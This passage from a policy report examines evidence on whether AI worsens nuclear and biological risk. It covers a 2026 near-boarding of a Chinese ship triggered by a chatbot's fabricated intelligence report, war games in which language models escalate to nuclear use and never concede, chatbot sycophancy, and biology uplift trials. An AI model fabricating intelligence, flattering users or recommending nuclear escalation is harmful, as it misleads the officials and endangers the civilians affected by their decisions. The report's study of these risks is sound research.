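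The objection is stronger in biology. Chatbot safeguards and DNA screening are easy to present as AI policy, but masks, better laboratory safety and investigators for the Biological Weapons Convention are not. Shulman and Thornley's package consists mostly of measures of this second kind. The Rome Declaration is broad but does not mention pandemics or biological weapons.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

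People who want to govern AI often borrow from nuclear history. Some propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often mentions it. Others want to build AI the way the United States built the bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". This approach could increase nuclear danger by encouraging a race between nuclear powers.

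The commentary in War on the Rocks compares a president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with a chief executive, who can decide to release a powerful AI model. The comparison works as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the executive answers mainly to investors. Armed forces also guard nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as possible.

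A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, summarised in Romanian in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, argues that inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI, and that comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes nuclear control look more successful than it was. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude from nuclear history that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

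Some writers think nuclear comparisons can help explain AI. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that the AI race is closer to the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and a miscalculation kills both, than to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The economist Thomas Schelling used games like chicken to explain how leaders could lose control of a nuclear crisis. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rivals can reach a stable arrangement, as the Cold War powers did with deterrence. The Stanford essay from CISAC uses nuclear winter as its comparison, because the harm from AI may spread through society in slow and uncertain ways.

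Whether the comparison makes people think the nuclear problem is solved probably depends on who is making it. Someone who wants an AI treaty has a reason to stress that arms control worked, which is what the columnist reposted by the Rim Country Gazette objected to. Abolitionists use the same history to argue that it didn't. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* responds to the alarm over AI by revisiting the magazine's 1945 editorials, which argued that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body controlled the bomb. It concludes that little has happened in 80 years to weaken that argument. These examples come from commentators and don't show which lesson the public takes away.

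### From alarm to law

The 1940s also show how slowly alarm can turn into policy. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946, but no international body ever took charge of the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and agreed to stop testing above ground only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The *Foreign Affairs* analysis argues that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, but even after Hiroshima, these two agreements took 18 years.

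Supporters of the Rome Declaration acknowledge its limits. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called it a useful starting point whose practical value "will depend on what follows". Kimball writes that even the principle of human control has no agreed definitions and no way to hold states to account, and that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to apply it.

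If concern about AI strengthens nuclear and biological security, lawmakers who cite AI should have passed rules on DNA orders, nuclear launch or disease monitoring that also apply to people who never use AI. A rule to screen every DNA order would be much stronger evidence than a rule to screen only orders placed through an AI tool. The rules should also have brought money and staff to these fields. Politicians known for worrying about AI should also be sponsoring nuclear and biological bills unrelated to AI.

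The sceptics expect AI clauses to pass while older agenda items stall, and declarations to come without inspectors or a budget. Those who believe in outright diversion expect governments to adopt fewer nuclear and biological measures than they would have if AI had never become a political issue.

The date of a law alone can't show whether concern about AI helped it pass. The United States had committed itself to a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in 2022, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so a later law requiring one may have had little to do with the alarm that followed. Hearings and earlier drafts are better evidence because they record what sponsors were arguing at the time. The best evidence that AI governance strengthens nuclear and biological security would be a measure that had failed for years and passed once its sponsors began to cite AI.

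## Evidence on AI in military intelligence and crisis decisions

These laws and safeguards matter more if AI misleads the people who make military decisions. The best-documented case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published an investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated through the American armed forces stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

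### The Chinese ship

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of the incident. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it to officers, to whom it looked like any other report. The military prepared to intercept the ship, armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the planned start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that it came from a chatbot, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a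 Chinese Ship*.

Somebody caught the error with an old kind of check, going back from the conclusion to the evidence behind it. What prompted them is not public. If officers always review the intelligence again before boarding a foreign ship, they would probably catch the next error of this kind too, but if one person happened to have doubts, the military was lucky. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed on its way to the people preparing the boarding, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

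All the sources for this story are anonymous. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, two that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The story is unlikely to be invented, since four people agreed on the outline, but they may all have heard the same internal account.

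The headline claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source and is really a prediction about China. There is a partial precedent from 1993, when American officials wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China protested bitterly, but no fighting followed. So intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot, and it need not lead to war. But the Americans did not storm the *Yinhe*, China was much weaker then, and the United States was not fighting Iran at the time.

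AI contributed to the 2026 error by supplying the wrong answer and by formatting the report, which may have mattered as much. When an analyst is hesitant, the writing shows it, and an experienced reader notices. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, says of AI-assisted writing in general that "it washes away signals about who the author is". The commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved, so automation bias cannot explain why they believed the report. They trusted it as officers trusted intelligence reports before chatbots existed. A label disclosing the use of AI might have helped them, whereas a warning not to trust AI would not have.

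It is unclear how common such errors are. A CNN source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites officials' complaints that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that no single set of rules governs its use. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. One known near miss among tens of millions of prompts could mean that serious errors are very rare, or that few become public.

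China's published reaction was mild. In the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Chinese analysts who used the case to argue for working with the United States on AI safety. They were commenting months later on a boarding that never happened, so what they said is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted if armed Americans had boarded the ship.

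### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that about 120 children died, while *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) reports more than 150 deaths in all. People immediately suspected AI because the military's targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, had reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets that day.

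The more detailed reporting points to old data. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes there, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

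Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, go further and argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Planners would have chosen the compound in advance from a list built up over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A web search could have revealed the school, as could comparing older and newer satellite photographs, which showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software for such comparisons existed, but reviewers would normally have requested one only after noticing something odd.

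A third explanation is haste, but haste on the day does little to explain this error, because the wrong entry had been in the database for years and planners had that time to correct it. American forces did hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, and the Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal warning that the Pentagon had underfunded human review. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first big AI project, told Semafor that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". If a day's list had 1,000 targets and each needed half an hour of one reviewer's time, an invented but modest figure, the list would take 500 hours to review. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, the optional check of the underlying intelligence.

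Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and that officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The published evidence makes it close to certain that outdated intelligence played a part, but AI's role is still a guess. Logs showing whether Maven recommended the building, and who last looked at it, would settle that question.

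The case still has some bearing on nuclear risk. Singer offered the reassurance that nuclear planners choose large, fixed targets long in advance and have little need of AI. Minab was also a fixed target chosen in advance, and its entry on the target list was wrong. A president relying on a nuclear plan built from an outdated list could misjudge how many civilians a strike would kill, and better software would make that less likely.

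### What the 95% figure counts

The widely repeated figure that chatbots used nuclear weapons in 95% of war games comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study at King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

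Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action had changed.

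The study contains two figures of 95%, and both mean 20 games out of 21.

| What happened in the game | Share of games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations | 100% |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% |
| At least one side reached 450 on the ladder, the level of battlefield nuclear use, or higher | 95% |
| At least one side reached 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, or higher | 76% |

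The headline of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the figure for nuclear signalling. Payne, quoted later on the page, gives the figure for battlefield use, as did much of the press. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

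The share of games with a nuclear detonation could be somewhat lower than 95%, because the paper defines the threshold as 450 or above, and the 850 rung is only a threat. Claude's explanation of one move to that rung described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game that went from conventional fighting straight to a strategic threat would meet the definition without a detonation. Payne does write, however, that the models used the weapons, and told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that they "do it routinely".

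The 95% figure depends more on counting whole games than on how crossing the line is defined. A game counts if either side crosses once, and a typical game had about 31 choices, two in each of nearly 16 turns. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of crossing, about 96% of games would include a crossing. Choices in a crisis are not independent, because each side reacts to the other, but the calculation shows that models could cross the line in 95% of games while mostly choosing not to. In the only one of the 21 games without a crossing, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals.

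All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less severe choice to the top of the escalation ladder.

Two other results are more worrying than the headline finding. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly; the mildest thing they did was return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. GPT-5.2 also crossed the 450 line in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances in open-ended games. Each deadline came with a particular story, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne acknowledges that the story may account for some of the difference. Still, a government that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could misjudge how it behaves when time is short.

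Real leaders are probably more careful than the models in the simulation, because they and their families can be killed. They can also lose territory and still govern, whereas in the simulation the side that held back tended to lose. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that steadied Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that the taboo on nuclear use may look strong only because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough. The study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better in the same game.

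### Single questions and real countries

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), reports a much lower figure. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in those the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

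Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The most likely reason these results differ from Payne's is that each model here answered a single question, while Payne's models faced an opponent who retaliated. If choices were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would also produce at least one nuclear use in nearly half of all games as long as Payne's.

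The models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second try might produce different advice. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

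The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). The difference could reflect prejudice in the training data or a fair reading of the two countries' policies, and the study's design cannot distinguish these explanations. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

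Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are artificial. When they added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also had no human answers for comparison. Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the American military, although the results do little to promote military use of AI.

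### Earlier games and human experts

Researchers had been running such games since the first chatbots became popular. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had models govern invented nations. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Later work they cite found that rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed the decisions, and that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The models in these early studies are long out of date, but the instability has persisted through several generations.

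Only a few studies have included human participants. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave teams of national security experts and teams of players simulated by AI models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described. The game had no nuclear options. *Human vs. Machine* also notes that when the American military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased.

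By contrast, Cerf and Waytz described war games in which AI was more restrained than senior leaders, though they gave no figures. The two results may not conflict, because an AI system that imitates a leader's calmer reasoning differs from a chatbot told to play a president with a reputation to defend, and models are plainly sensitive to such instructions.

None of these games includes the arrangement governments are creating, in which a model advises and a person decides. If a staff officer asks a model for options, Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the list will fairly often include a nuclear threat, and Slovic and Lin's survey suggests that the list affects the choice. War games between models cannot show whether an experienced leader would follow such advice.

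### Do people defer to software?

In the 1999 study *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

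During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the operators had learned to trust the system's software.

The tendency to trust AI too much varies with experience. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. CNN's sources had a related worry, that younger analysts who are used to chatbots check them less. Familiarity alone may put analysts at risk of trusting AI too much, and proper training might reduce that risk.

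Unlike older aids, chatbots can argue fluently. In a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school, described by Defense One, people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A February 2026 Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users affected them much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

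In *Computer says, "war"*, an introduction to a set of articles on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that AI's imitation of human reasoning is itself a hazard. Leaders who mistake a system's output for considered judgement will be more willing to defer to it, and may also feel less responsible for the result.

Ordinary volunteers with little at stake are a poor model of a defence secretary. Officers are trained to question reports and face worse consequences for a wrong answer. But they also have less sleep and time, and work with evidence that outsiders cannot check. Leaders have advisers who disagree with one another, which gives some protection as long as the advisers have not all consulted the same system. The experiments make it likely that staff officers and analysts will sometimes accept a bad answer, as one apparently did in the ship case. They are much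 weaker evidence about presidents and prime ministers, who seldom read a machine's output directly.

### Fabricated images in two conflicts

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were a good test of whether fakes could push leaders into a nuclear crisis, because both countries have nuclear weapons and false material spread widely. In one doctored video, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. People also passed off old footage and video game clips as combat.

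A fabricated image did reach one senior official. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The newspaper had not printed this. A fake front page had been circulating online, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed it.

Neither fake is known to have changed a military decision. Dar repeated a flattering false claim after the shooting had stopped, and the admission attributed to Chaudhry would have misled Indian viewers far more than the Indian air force, which had its own radar. The most important decisions, such as India's strikes on Pakistani air bases, concerned real events that both governments could observe. The fakes may have made compromise harder by persuading each public that its side was winning, but ordinary patriotic reporting also encouraged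 that belief, and nobody has separated their effects.

The Iran war of 2026 offers even less support for the idea that an enemy's fake could start a crisis. The AI Frontiers commentary notes that American leaders have shared AI-generated images, but sharing an image is very different from giving an order because of it. The false claim with the clearest path to American commanders in that war was the report about the Chinese ship, which did not come from an enemy. Unlike a video on social media, it had a classified origin, an official format and a sender inside the system. This gives intelligence staff more reason to worry about their own software than about the software the public uses.

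Still, the absence of a known case is only weak reassurance. Governments often keep secret for decades what leaders saw during a crisis, and a leader who had acted on a fake would have good reason not to mention it. The two conflicts suggest that fakes don't easily override good sensors, but they don't show what fakes would do in a crisis that depends on judging the other side's intentions.

### Better analysis, and better forecasts

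AI can also prevent errors. The best example is Minab, if Albergotti's sources are right that software comparing photographs would have detected the new walls. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful ones for a person to examine. This modest use suits AI because checking thousands of old entries is dull work that people do badly. A false flag would take a few minutes to check, whereas a chatbot's false claim about a ship's cargo led to aircraft being launched.

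Erskine and Miller mention that Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested a system for predicting Taliban attacks, and that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested ways to anticipate aggression by other states. Success at predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan is little evidence that a system could predict a nuclear first strike, because the insurgents attacked often enough to provide plenty of examples to learn from, while there are no examples of a nuclear first strike.

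Payne's games show how a good forecaster can fail. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that runs to 1,000, and GPT-5.2's by 97. In games with deadlines, some predictions failed at the moment when they mattered. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack by GPT-5.2, which had a record of threatening and then holding back. GPT-5.2 instead chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that such a record might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

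Human analysts also miss turning points. Israel, for example, failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973 after a series of false alarms. AI that is right about ordinary weeks is still useful, but average accuracy is the wrong measure for crisis warning because almost all the harm comes from a handful of turning points. A government that buys a forecasting system because of its average score might also be tempted to cut the staff who would have doubted its forecasts.

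### What would settle more

The public knows about the ship because people talked to CNN, and press accounts like this can't show how often AI misleads the military. Armed forces can document their errors more thoroughly when they choose to. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a friendly jet for a missile and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which reconstructs the minutes before and after. The admiral who wrote the investigation report recommended sending it to dozens of units so that they could change their practices. A similar report on the Chinese ship would show what prompted the last-minute check. Public collections of AI failures are no substitute for such investigations. One military entry in the AI Incident Database, about an unmanned Navy vessel that flipped a support boat in 2025, relies on a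 single press report.

Near misses need reporting as well as accidents. American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties, and analysts who catch a chatbot's mistake could have the same arrangement. A count of these mistakes would mean little without comparing how often intelligence reports written with and without AI turn out to be wrong. Reviewers would have to check a random sample of both, because otherwise AI would look worse simply because people had started looking for its mistakes.

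Trials with serving officers could test how AI affects human judgment in a crisis, which war games between machines leave open. Teams would receive the same crisis file with one false report hidden in it. Half would work with an AI assistant and half with the usual staff summaries, and some teams in each half would have a tight deadline. The researchers would record who found the false report, how long it took and what the team recommended. Some files should also contain a true warning that a human summary had missed, so that the trial could detect benefits from AI as well as harm.

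Such a trial is affordable. If 10% of officers without AI and 20% of those with it acted on the false report, a trial would need about 200 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more to test whether the deadline made the effect worse. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their benchmark questions, which would show whether a model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers is unusually aggressive or typical of the people who write about nuclear strategy.

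Officers in a trial know that nobody will die, and presidents rarely take part in such exercises. Incident records capture decisions made under real fear, but nobody can rerun the day without the chatbot to see what difference it made. If both kinds of evidence agreed, for example if officers missed more planted errors with AI and audits found more errors in AI-assisted reports, the case that AI compounds catastrophe risks would be much stronger than anything now public. If both showed fewer errors with AI, the ship incident would look more like the *Yinhe* case, a familiar kind of intelligence failure.

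## Evidence on AI and biological risk

Biology has a large controlled trial of AI assistance, which military intelligence lacks. The trial compared people working with and without AI, and assessors who didn't know who had used it recorded who succeeded. AI made almost no difference to the main result. Yet language models beat virologists on written tests, and some planning studies report large gains from AI. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure uplift.

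A knowledge test is the cheapest way to study whether AI adds to biological risk. Researchers put hard questions to a model and to specialists and compare the scores, which shows what the model can answer but not whether a beginner would know what to ask. In a planning study, volunteers write an attack plan or a laboratory protocol, some with AI and some with only web search, and graders mark the documents. Nobody carries the plans out, so the graders must guess which ones would work. In a laboratory trial, volunteers do the physical work with harmless materials. This comes closest to testing whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon, but according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, the largest such trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

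A model can do very well on a test and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different methods. It recommends separately measuring how much models help with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, with separate results for lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states.

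### Written plans and a virology exam

Early planning studies found little benefit from language models. In a study published by the research institute RAND in 2024, 15 teams played attackers, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), and that RAND used models from summer 2023. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

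Concern grew in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with several partners. Test-takers identify the most likely cause of a failed experiment, using knowledge that virologists learn from colleagues and can't easily look up. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

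In a February 2026 study by Scale AI's research division, novices using language models scored 28% on the virology test, which was higher than the virologists' score but lower than the models' score alone. Exam questions are tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, partly because earlier tests relied on images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. Companies don't all run the same test. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 virology questions that require images.

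### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in summer 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and worked alone with no training except in safety and in using chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without chatbots, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

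The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five people with only the internet (6.6%) and four with AI (5.2%) completed all three. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would probably have detected a rise from 5% to 25%, but reliably detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group.

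AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of chatbots fell as the weeks passed.

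DNA assembly was the one task that fewer people finished with AI than without it. In their November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues trace much of this to bad advice. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made poor lab technique look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several items and then used the wrong ones. According to laboratory notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

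If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right materials despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models, but not evidence of a lasting limit.

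### Newer assessments

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is more worrying. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used AI rather than only the internet. For example, if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, just over half of the AI group would have. The institute also reports that novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers for this claim, and the link may exist because keener participants used the model more. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

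Amazon's study (Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) had 527 participants without expertise, 139 of whom were assigned to biology. Some planned an attack with a pre-release Amazon model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. AI counted as making a material difference only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Biology showed no such gain, and the experts rated the instruction in only 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans as equal to an expert's, compared with 69% for chemical plans.

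A strict rule like this can miss real but modest help. Amazon was also testing its own product, although it did report material uplift for radiological weapons and retrained the model before release. Reflection's test of written plans is weaker evidence. It had 20 novices and no internet-only group, and the median score was zero with either of the two models, so it couldn't show much difference between them.

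Specialists may gain more from AI than beginners do. In a 2026 system card, a safety assessment published with a model, Anthropic reported a planning trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those using Claude averaged 0.64 out of 1, significantly more than the 0.37 averaged by those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable. Nobody has published a laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's with experienced biologists, and models are still poor at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and compared their choices with the laboratory's own. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence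 hint often showed that they had the knowledge.

#### Models that design

The studies above measure help from chatbots, but some biologists worry more about models trained on DNA and proteins, which can propose sequences that don't occur in nature. In September 2026 the synthetic biologist Drew Endy told The New York Times that the effect of chatbots on biological risk had been fairly limited so far, but that specialised models could change this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect and kill bacteria.

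The experiment demonstrated a capability but did not measure uplift. Skilled scientists made and tested the viruses, which attack only bacteria, and no comparison group worked without AI. It showed that a virus designed on a computer can work in the laboratory, which was still in doubt for the chemical designs of 2022. A state laboratory might gain a great deal from such designs. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked requests about pathogens, some of which appeared to come from state laboratories abroad.

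Safeguards for design models are also less settled than those for chatbots. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that removing dangerous data before training an openly available protein model was effective and left its other abilities largely intact. But users may be able to restore the missing abilities with further training.

### What forecasters make of it

Researchers have asked people to estimate the chance of an epidemic because no experiment can measure it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters in 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting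 test, and 0.4% if AI companies then protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers. It assumes that AI enables a further 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. By its estimate, the annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The table applies that figure, and the experts' minimum of 100,000, to the institute's estimates.

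| Situation | Chance a year | Chance over ten years | Average deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | Average deaths a year, at 1.4 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capabilities | 0.3% | 3.0% | 300 | 4,200 |
| With them | 1.5% | 14.0% | 1,500 | 21,000 |
| With them and the safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 400 | 5,600 |

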